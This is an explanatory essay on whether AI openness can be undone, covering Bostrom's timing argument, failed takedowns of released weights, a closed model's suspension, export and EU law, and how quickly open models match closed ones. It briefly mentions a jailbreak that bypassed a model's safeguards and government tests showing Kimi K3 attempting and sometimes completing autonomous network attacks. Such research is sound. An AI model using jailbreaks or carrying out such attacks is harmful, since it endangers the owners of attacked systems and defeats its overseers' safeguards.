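# Can AI openness be undone? Published methods, released models and the plan to close later

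## What is the plan to be open early and closed later, and what is the objection to it?

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) development means making public the work that goes into an AI system, such as its methods, its code and the finished model. Publication speeds up research and lets more people use the results, but it also helps anyone who wants to build or misuse a dangerous system. Around 2016, some developers and researchers proposed handling this conflict with an open-early, close-later plan, in which a developer publishes freely while AI is weak and stops when AI becomes dangerous. The main objection is that publication can't be undone. Papers stay in print, people keep the models they downloaded, and researchers remember what they learned, so a developer who closes late may keep very little secret.

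### What a developer can make public

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs that compute their output using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. An open-weight model's weights are available for anyone to download, though its developer usually keeps back the training data and the full details of the training method. A closed model's weights stay on the machines of its developer or a hosting company, and outsiders can use the model only through that company's service. The frontier is the most capable models at a given time, open or closed.

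Weights are one of several things that a developer can share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) lists openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. Bostrom adds that ideas also spread when staff and interns change employers, which a publication policy does not control. Each kind of openness is a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have gone much further, for example by putting webcams and microphones in their research meetings, as Bostrom points out.

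The AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, sorts the list into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on an ethics board), and argues for deciding on each item separately. Reddel (2020), in the bachelor's thesis *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, extends the two groups to eleven entries, adding software libraries and the timing and audience of a release. Reddel files trained models under source code, and the two 2016 lists do not mention them. The early arguments are therefore about ideas and code, and applying them to weights takes a further step. The public stock is all the technical material (methods, code, data and weights) that is already public at a given date.

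The open-early, close-later plan is a policy over years and covers everything a developer produces. In a staged release, the developer makes one model available in steps, for example as a hosted service first and as downloadable weights some months later. OpenAI did something similar with its GPT-2 language model in 2019, when it released four versions of increasing size over nine months. Because a staged release widens access gradually, the developer can stop at any step if something goes wrong. Under the open-early plan, the developer takes the irreversible steps first and finds out afterwards whether they were mistakes.

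OpenAI also uses the term "iterative deployment", which its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), explains in *Our principles* as releasing successively stronger systems so that society has time to adapt to each. This policy concerns access to products, and he does not commit there to publishing or withholding the research behind them.

### Early statements of the plan

OpenAI started in late 2015 with openness in its name, and its founders soon had to answer the charge that openness was dangerous. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, one of the founders. Hassabis had seen interviews in which Musk and others praised open-source AI, and he warned that their approach might increase the risk to the world. The exchange is part of the court record in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026)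 reproduces it.

Hassabis pointed Musk to a blog essay, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The essay grants that OpenAI's approach makes most sense if the main worry is who controls the AIs. It then discusses a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities increase very abruptly. In its example, a system goes from the level of a farm animal to far beyond any human within a month.

Ilya Sutskever, another founder, answered the essay the same day in an email to his colleagues. He restated its argument, which assumes that AI will take off abruptly and that making it safe takes extra work. In that case, a laboratory that publishes everything helps any unscrupulous group with enormous amounts of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He proposed that the laboratory "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He took the name OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once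 it exists, not that the laboratory had to share its science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" and copied in Altman and a fourth founder, Greg Brockman.

Sutskever wants to close later for safety, but his reason for being open early is that it helps with hiring, so he gives no argument that early openness does any public good. Bostrom leaves hiring out of his own assessment because it benefits the developer, and he is asking what is good for the world. Sutskever's plan also deals poorly with the scenario his email set out to answer. If a system can go from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, a laboratory that plans to close as it nears that point has to notice in time and act within those weeks.

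Two years later the plan became public policy. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to provide public goods, which at the time included publishing most of its AI research. It also said it expected to publish less of that research in future for safety and security reasons, while sharing more research on safety, policy and standards. In the same document, it pledged to stop competing with any careful project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) before it did. OpenAI gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The Charter has no comparable trigger, such as a level of capability, for publishing less, so it is hard for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI closed on time, early or late.

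### Bostrom's argument about timing

Bostrom's paper gives the reasoning that the email and the Charter lack. His main argument against open science and open code is that if all developers have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data. He expects more groups to end up near the frontier as a result. The leader then cannot slow down, for instance to spend six months on a safety mechanism, without the risk of losing its lead to somebody less careful.

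Bostrom adds that the best policy may depend on timing. If the kind of AI for which control becomes critical is still a long way off, whatever a developer publishes now would probably have spread by the final stage even without publication. Early publication would then do little to tighten the final race, and the world could have the near-term benefits of openness (wider use of current techniques, less duplicated research) without the long-term drawback. Bostrom says this works only if the project can start out open and switch to a closed policy at the right time.

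The argument is easier to examine with symbols, which Bostrom does not use here. Let a developer discover a method at time t. Let L be the time outsiders would need to obtain the method if the developer kept it secret, whether by discovering it themselves, by hiring someone who knows it or by piecing it together. Let T be the date at which the final stage begins. Publishing the method at t changes what rivals know at T only if

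t + L > T.

If L is two years and the final stage is ten years away, secrecy about a method found today would run out eight years before the final stage, so publishing it gives up no advantage that the developer would still have had at T. But secrecy about a method found six months before T would keep it from rivals for the first eighteen months of the final stage.

The inequality covers one method at a time, so it leaves out what rivals build on a published method in the meantime. Early publication makes that later work happen sooner too. Bostrom discusses this acceleration separately and judges that marginal increases in openness would have at most a modest influence on the speed of AI development. He gives no measurement to support this judgement, and the timing argument depends on it more than his text makes clear.

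The argument that something would have spread anyway also suits ideas better than weights. Different groups often reach the same idea independently, but nobody independently rediscovers a particular file of weights. For weights, the argument requires that some other developer would have paid to train a comparable model and then released it, which depends on the budgets and policies of a few organisations.

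Bostrom also argues that the plan undermines one of the main reasons to favour openness, the hope that it will prevent a small group from monopolising the benefits of advanced AI. If competing developers trust that they will share in the benefits even when they lose the race, they have less motive to put speed before safety. But openness that a developer can reverse, he writes, "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share. OpenAI's history illustrates the problem. Sutskever stated his reservation in a private email while the founders were praising open source in public. OpenAI (2024) published the passage on its website after Musk sued, to show that Musk had understood that the mission did not require open-sourcing AGI.

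A developer that plans to be open early and closed later can stop publishing on any day, so its promise to share gives rivals no assurance about its future systems. Its past releases do not provide that assurance either, even though it cannot take them back. Because those releases are permanent, they also undermine the secrecy the developer wants later.

An early form of the objection appears in footnote 55 of the paper (note 25 in the version that the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017). Just before it, Bostrom says that people who oppose openness at the late stages may still favour it early on, because its drawbacks are smaller then. He adds in the footnote that if switching from closed to open is easier than switching back, starting out open could carry an important opportunity cost. A closed developer can still open next year, so it has option value, the gain from keeping a choice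 open until more is known. Once a developer has published a result, it can only choose what to do with the next one. Bostrom leaves the footnote conditional and does not estimate the size of the opportunity cost.

Bostrom suggests that near-term openness could also be hard to reverse, either because it becomes a norm in the field or because particular developers make commitments they cannot easily back out of. His remarks on recruitment suggest how this might happen. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, and the most capable young ones have the most to gain from it. A laboratory that hires them on the promise of publication will meet resistance if it withdraws that promise. Bostrom sees a drawback in such a lock-in, because it would keep the race tight, but also a benefit, because it would make the promise to share believable.

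Reddel turns the idea into a formal model in which the field moves step by step through the eleven dimensions, and each step depends on earlier ones. In the model, the field can get locked in at only one point, where every dimension is open. Because a bias towards openness is built into the model, this result illustrates Bostrom's worry but is not independent evidence for it. OpenAI's founding culture of openness did not stop it from announcing in 2018 that it would publish less.

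### The objection in three steps

Written out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. What a developer releases persists. It remains available after the developer stops releasing.
2. What persists is enough for others to rebuild the frontier.
3. So closing late changes little.

The conclusion needs both premises, but people who make the argument tend to prove the first and assume the second. Premise 1 is about what is public, and premise 2 is about what a competent group can do with it, using its own money and within a certain time. Premise 1 can be true even if premise 2 is false.

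One reason is that published work is incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Krakovna notes that it is hard to reconstruct code from papers and data alone. A neural network's results depend on the hardware and on hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training and find hard to tune. Part of the skill is tacit knowledge that people gain by doing the work and that written accounts do not fully convey. Bostrom adds that ideas in general take time and effort to copy and implement, so an originator can have an effective monopoly for a time even over an idea it has given away.

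Developers need computing power and data as well as knowledge, and on Bostrom's own account these remain unequal when algorithms are shared. Bill Hibbard, who was campaigning for open-source AI, addressed the question of a fast takeoff in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by considering how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. The bad actor in Sutskever's argument would also need an overwhelming amount of hardware, which public code does not provide.

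Weights released this year will be exactly as capable in five years, but the frontier will probably have advanced. Others can build on the released weights by training them further, merging them or compressing them, but premise 1 does not settle the empirical question of whether the resulting models reach the new frontier.

Improvements in algorithmic efficiency strengthen the objection, because they reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A group that cannot afford to match this year's best model may be able to afford it three years from now, though the frontier will have moved by then. Whether matching an old frontier is enough depends on the danger. Bostrom fears that a careless developer will overtake a careful one, and in that race the distance to the current frontier matters. Somebody who fears that a model will help an amateur make a biological weapon is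 worried about a fixed threshold, and followers who cross it three years late still pose that danger. Premise 2 is much easier to satisfy in the second case, and closing late can then at most delay the danger.

Evidence that followers catch up does not prove premise 2 either. The open–closed lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open-weight model matching it, measures how fast followers catch up but not how they do it. They may have used old public methods, as the objection supposes, but they may also have used papers published after the leader closed, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If they used distillation, the closed model was itself the source, and the remedy would be tighter control of access to it, whatever the leader had published years before.

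### "It would have spread anyway"

A premise similar to Bostrom's, that information spreads regardless, appears in the current dispute over open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that supporters of these models answer proposals for a ban by saying that bad people will get them in any case and good people can use them for defence. Supporters use the premise to argue that releasing a model does little harm. It is an equally strong argument against secrecy, because keeping a secret achieves little if outsiders would soon have obtained it anyway.

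The inequality shows why, because L appears in it only once and applies to both policies. In the table, the final stage is ten years away and L varies. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Time outsiders need (L) | Publishing a method found today | Withholding a method found six months before the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Costs nothing at the final stage | Gains nothing: the secret is out three months before the stage begins |
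| 2 years | Costs nothing at the final stage | Keeps the method exclusive for the first 18 months |
| 12 years | Gives away a secret that would have lasted two years into the final stage | Keeps the method exclusive for 11 and a half years |

Only the middle row supports the plan. There L is short compared with the wait and long compared with the time the leader needs at the end. In the top row, early openness does no harm and late closing doesn't help, so a developer could stay open throughout without losing anything, at least as far as methods go. In the bottom row, secrecy works so well that early openness gives up something valuable. A developer who defends the plan has to believe the middle row is correct, and cannot argue from the top row when publishing and from the bottom row when closing.

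The table holds L constant, but there is good reason to doubt that it is. Bostrom mentions that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill that lets them keep up with the state of the art. Years of published methods, free code and open conferences build the same capacity in outsiders. If so, early openness shortens L for everything the developer discovers later, including what it withholds. This could happen even if the old releases don't contain the frontier, as long as they have produced enough capable groups that the next secret won't stay secret for long. But L could grow if frontier training becomes so expensive that few groups can test their guesses, or if the methods come to depend more on tacit knowledge.

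## Can a released model be withdrawn?

The objection's first premise, that whatever a developer releases stays available, is easiest to test on weights, because they are specific files and anyone can check whether they are still online after the developer tries to remove them. Meta tried to remove released weights in 2023, and Microsoft and Runway tried in 2024. Copies remained available after all three attempts, although the attempts made the models harder for some people to get.

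### Why copies survive

Meta released the language model LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, with about 118 billion weights in total. At two bytes per weight, they take up roughly 236 gigabytes and fit on one external hard drive, and a copy performs exactly as well as the original. The programmer shawwn, who published a script for downloading all four sizes, timed the transfer at 98 minutes on a server in Chicago. By comparison, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

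Anyone who has a copy of a released model can upload it elsewhere, usually to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, or GitHub, a site for sharing code. The companies that run these sites can delete the file. A torrent is harder to stop because the people downloading the file send pieces of it to one another, and no central server holds it.

Users can also shrink the files, commonly by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from sixteen bits to four cuts the largest LLaMA from about 130 gigabytes to about 33, which lowers its quality somewhat but makes it small enough to run on a well-equipped personal computer. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on such machines. Justine (2023), a volunteer on the project, wrote a month later that a new way of loading the weights had halved the memory the program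 needed.

Further training produces a derivative model, which has most of the original's abilities but different numbers in its files. Derivatives are harder to police than exact copies, which a host can recognise by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. The hash changes if any part of the file changes, so even a little further training prevents a match.

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot turn it off and has no record of who is using it.

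Bengio and colleagues conclude that releases of open weights are irreversible and that there is no way to carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Developers cannot reliably repair a released model either, because users may ignore an update, whereas the host of a closed model can fix it for everybody at once. Removing a model from GitHub or Hugging Face still creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, they write, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

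### Meta and LLaMA, 2023

Meta intended to share LLaMA's weights only with researchers it approved case by case, under a licence for noncommercial research. On Friday 3 March 2023 someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop soon found the model easy to get through several torrents. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. *Fortune* covered the leak five days after the link appeared (Guzman, 2023, *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). Meta did not deny the leak and defended its practice of sharing models with researchers.

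Meta then started asking websites to remove copies. One GitHub repository it had complained about was offline by the time Vice reported on the requests. On 20 March an agent for Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice against llama-dl, the repository with shawwn's download script. Meta (2023) claimed in the notice that all or most of the forks (other users' copies of the repository) also infringed its rights. GitHub took action against the whole network of 403 repositories.

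This was a large takedown, but llama-dl contained directions for downloading the weights from another server, so removing it left the files in place. In a copy of the repository on another site, shawwn says that Meta also cut off his original download link within hours, and that he then moved the files elsewhere.

An archived copy of its GitHub page shows that the repository itself was back by May 2024, at the address in Meta's notice. It is unclear how it returned, but a counter notice is one possible route. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, if the person accused of infringement files one, GitHub waits 10 to 14 days and then restores the content, unless the copyright owner has gone to court by then.

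Three months after the leak, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk beforehand and how it was changing its policies given LLaMA's "unrestrained availability".

LLaMA is a slightly odd test of the open-early plan, because Meta formally controlled who got the files. But that control should have made recall easier, since Meta could tell any host that its copy was unauthorised. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot do that.

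### Microsoft and WizardLM-2, 2024

A team at Microsoft Research Asia deliberately released the language model WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later. The announcement also disappeared, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. The team apologised in a post of 16 April, which Android Authority reproduced, saying that it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. According to a press report that Slashdot relayed, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must test whether a model can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content, before the company releases it.

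By the time Microsoft deleted the model, several people had downloaded the files and uploaded them again to the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers on its own machines, added WizardLM-2 to its service at almost the same time that Microsoft withdrew the model. OctoAI kept it available as an experimental offering under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and published its own toxicity test results.

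The name came from how Microsoft had made the model, by further training Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. Even if Microsoft had recalled every copy of its own model, most of the work would therefore have remained public. Anyone with the skill and a fairly modest amount of computing power could have trained Mixtral further.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because a required test was missing, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The case is therefore good evidence of how fast a model spreads, but not of how hard people would have worked to contain a harmful one. Microsoft could have sent repeated notices to hosts, as Meta did, but these reports contain no sign that it tried.

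### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024

In 2022, Runway, a company that makes AI tools for images and video, published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. An archived copy of RunwayML's Hugging Face page for the model, *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, shows the files still in place on 25 August 2024. In a notice titled *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai tells people who need the model after August 2024 to use another source. Runway therefore removed the page around the end of that month. Its reason is unclear.

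Runway's old Hugging Face address for Stable Diffusion 1.5 now produces an error, but copies of the model are still available elsewhere. When aki0327 asked for help on Hugging Face's forum, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, somebody replied with the address of another repository that had the same content. Comfy-Org's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, offers what Comfy-Org describes as the exact file that Runway uploaded, with an identical hash. flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* offers a mirror with no connection to Runway, which was still online in August 2026, two years after the removal. Another Hugging Face account, ckpt, has a copy that people downloaded 9,410 times in one month. DeepInfra, which rents out access to models, was still listing Stable Diffusion 1.5 in September 2025.

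Runway's removal did temporarily break some programs, which looked up the model's settings at Runway's address every time they loaded a related file. Nair, a developer who posted a workaround, explained that people with a saved copy could continue as before, while everyone else had to point the program to a different address.

Somebody had already asked Hugging Face to take down the same page when it belonged to Runway. In the discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face marked the repository as having disputed rights because it did not know what Runway and another company, Stability AI, had agreed. The page was nonetheless up in August 2024. When several organisations have contributed to a model, it may be unclear who is entitled to recall it.

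By 2024 this recall had little practical importance. The file had survived intact, but Comfy-Org describes the image-generation model as several major generations behind and keeps it for purposes such as testing old software.

All three models had famous makers and eager users. A model that only a few people have downloaded could well disappear for good when its maker deletes it, and no journalist would report it. These cases therefore overstate how reliably weights persist in general. They are still a fair guide to the models that matter for the plan, because a model close to the frontier will attract thousands of downloads on its first day.

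### Whom a takedown stops

A takedown can work for casual users, who get a model from the first place they look, if the host also removes copies that appear later. After the takedowns of WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, new copies appeared on Hugging Face itself, so a casual user needed one more search or a question on a forum to find one.

Removing models from one site can also send users to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media then found about 5,000 models of real people on Hugging Face, where users had re-uploaded them from Civitai, some with a program that moved them in batches. More copies may exist elsewhere, but the gap between the two numbers fits the view of Bengio and colleagues that removal by a host is a barrier for many people but not all.

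Companies have more to lose than individuals, because lawyers and regulators can find them and customers may ask where a model came from. A business that built a product on the leaked LLaMA risked a lawsuit, since Meta had licensed the model only for research. But if a developer only deletes its own page for a model, other companies don't have to stop using it. OctoAI and DeepInfra kept selling access to models after their developers had withdrawn them.

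If a developer withdraws a model because of a fault, companies are also the users it most needs to warn. Bengio and colleagues point out that businesses that build an open-weight model into their own systems inherit its flaws, including weaknesses to attack. The developer can publish a warning, but these businesses may not read it.

Someone who plans to misuse a model can save a copy on the day of release, before anyone knows of a reason to withdraw it, and a later takedown won't affect them. How much a takedown helps therefore depends on who causes the harm. If the harm comes from large numbers of opportunists, as with fake nude pictures or spam, making the model a little harder to find should prevent some of it. But a takedown is nearly useless against a plot to build a biological weapon, which might involve three or four people who prepared in advance.

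### A closed model withdrawn: Fable 5, 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic showed how much easier it is to withdraw a closed model than an open one. It had just released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 model with added limits on uses such as hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

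An Associated Press report from 10:29 that evening, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), confirms that both models were already offline. The Commerce Department had not yet responded to the AP's questions. Ghaffary and Eastland later reported for Bloomberg, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, that the department had issued the order in a private letter and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic said it would restore access from 1 July.

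The company had thus withdrawn a model from all its users in about five hours, which it could do because they were all sending requests to machines it controlled. WizardLM-2 was public for a similar length of time, which was long enough that Microsoft could no longer withdraw it.

It is unclear whether the order was justified. Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could also be found by other public models. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the government relented once Anthropic had eased its worries about people bypassing the safeguards. A closed model can be suspended during talks and then returned to service, even if the original alarm was mistaken, but open weights can't be suspended in this way after release.

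Supporters of open weights can draw the opposite lesson from the same episode. The order named foreign nationals, yet American customers lost access too, and nobody outside Anthropic and the government had a say. Someone running a downloaded model would not have been affected.

A closed model, too, can be withdrawn only while its weights stay private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. But they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and a developer could not recall a stolen model any more than a published one. Withdrawing a service also leaves customers with the answers they have already saved.

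### What the law can add

Copyright and licences give a developer only weak legal power over a released model. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training procedure sets the numbers rather than a human author. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably. The licence also reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the downloaded files give Runway no means of doing so. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's later open-weight models, which researchers in China allegedly used for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

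Governments have more power than developers to withdraw a released model, at least on paper. Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for safety measures when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk on a European scale. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers apply from August 2026.

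The Act takes the terms "withdraw" and "recall" from product safety law. For AI systems, it defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting a system back from users or disabling its use. A maker of faulty toasters can do both, because it knows its retailers and can ask customers to return the goods. A publisher of model weights can partly withdraw a model by deleting its own page and ending its own hosted service, but it cannot recall the model, because it doesn't know who has the files and cannot disable them. Article 93 would be effective against a closed model such as Fable 5, but against an open model it would be effective mostly before release.

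European officials seem to have accepted this. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code of practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and emphasises safeguards before release and documentation of the risks for later users.

American export law has for years excluded public information. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, kept to that principle when it put model weights under export control for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and companies would have needed permission to send their weights to much of the world. The rule exempted published weights, as well as closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model, however much computation their training took.

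This second exemption makes sense if public weights cannot be recalled, because guarding a model achieves little when foreigners can download a better one. But it also means that a single developer could have lifted the controls on its competitors' closed models by releasing a stronger open one. The rule never had this effect, because the department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it was dropping the rule.

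The order against Fable 5 was also an export control, and Ghaffary and Eastland note that it raised legal questions about whether such controls can govern access to a model. Whatever the answer, the order worked because one company held the weights and obeyed. The weights of older open models are already abroad, so the American dispute of 2026 over restricting open weights can only be about future releases and who may use them.

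Chinese rules matter here because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have become particularly important providers of open-weight models, as Bengio and colleagues point out. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Özcan and colleagues, they apply to both open and closed models and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Chinese regulators can shut down a chatbot or have a foreign one blocked, and they could probably make a Chinese developer delete its own pages.

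The Measures do not cover a copy of the same model on a server in Frankfurt serving customers in Germany. German and European authorities could act against the company that runs it if they had grounds of their own. To remove a model everywhere, the authorities in each country with copies would have to agree to remove it, and Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on how to govern open-weight models.

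## How long does it take others to match a model that was withheld?

How much a developer gains by no longer releasing weights depends on how soon someone else releases a comparable model. Developers of open-weight models took about four months to come close to one closed model and well over a year to match another. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 are between three and eight months, but several flaws in these estimates make open-weight models look closer than they are.

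### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 with a paper on how it had built the model. It released a version with about 124 million weights but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, as well as the training data and training code. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. It acknowledged that some researchers already had the skill to reproduce its results, but hoped that holding back would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats this staged release as the standard example of a developer using time as a policy tool.

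On 22 August 2019, 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version with 1.5 billion weights. They had followed OpenAI's description, gathered a similar collection of web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most of the standard tests. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

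For the last 75 days, then, OpenAI was withholding a model when anyone could get a near equivalent elsewhere. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and cited a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The half-size version, public since 20 August, had scored 6.72. By that measure, the last step of the staged release added very little risk.

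GPT-2 was easy to match because OpenAI had published the method and two people with some institutional help could afford the computing. Under those conditions, withholding only the weights kept the model exclusive for about six months.

The cost of matching GPT-2 has fallen roughly 900-fold in seven years, through cheaper computing, better data and more efficient algorithms. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000, for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. In July 2024 he trained a model of the same size and design in 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $672. In January 2026 his nanochat project matched GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in three hours, for about $73, and by March he had cut this to about two hours and $48.

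Karpathy's figures, however, are for matching a seven-year-old model with thoroughly documented methods, so they are of little use for estimating how long others will take to match a new model for the first time.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and with more time to think. It did not release the weights or explain how it had done the training, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

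The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with downloadable weights and a paper on its training. That was 130 days after OpenAI released a preview of o1 and 46 days after it released the finished model. Whether DeepSeek learned partly from OpenAI's outputs is disputed.

R1 matched o1 on some tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, it solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.2 percent for the finished o1. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, R1 scored 49.2 percent and o1 scored 48.9. R1 scored lower on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 percent against 75.7. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, scored R1 at 15.8 percent and o1 at between 20.5 and 35 percent, depending on how long o1 could think. R1 also worked only with text, while the finished o1 could read images.

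Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 scored 142.2 on this index, about level with the finished o1 at 142.7. DeepSeek had reached o1's level within months, but by then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 147.

GPT-4 stayed ahead for much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a test in which they write machine-learning code for unusual problems. The first open-weight model to equal GPT-4 on that test was Llama-3-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, sixteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI had disclosed little about how it built GPT-4 or the model discussed above, so secrecy about the method does not explain why GPT-4's lead lasted so much longer.

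R1's test scores may also be a poor measure of how useful it was. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the best open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay closed developers for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but customers care about more than how well a model scores in mathematics competitions.

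### Kimi K3, 2026

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 1,800 times as many as GPT-2. Axios reported on launch day that K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and described alarm in Washington (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Moonshot published the full weights eleven days later, on 27 July, as Lv (2026) confirms in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

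K3's standing depends heavily on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) collects the comparisons, most of which the models' own developers ran:

- In building websites and other user interfaces, K3 entered a public ranking at number one. Developers vote in it without knowing which model produced what.
- In work at a computer's command line it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol.
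- In repairing real software it scored 81.2, against 86.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.
- In professional office work Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and on its usual formula a lead of this size means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 percent of the time.

The gap was much wider in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran on K3 before its weights were public. One test covers 41 real vulnerabilities in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the victim's machine, the worst outcome for a victim, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Another test simulates a 32-step attack on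 a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Even so, for a fixed danger of this kind, a model's average performance matters less than whether it can succeed at all.

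Moonshot released K3's weights eleven days after launching the model as a service, which amounted to a very short staged release. AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, after finding that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot still released the weights four days later, as planned. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 but delayed its weights until it had finished safety work.

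### How researchers calculate the open–closed lag

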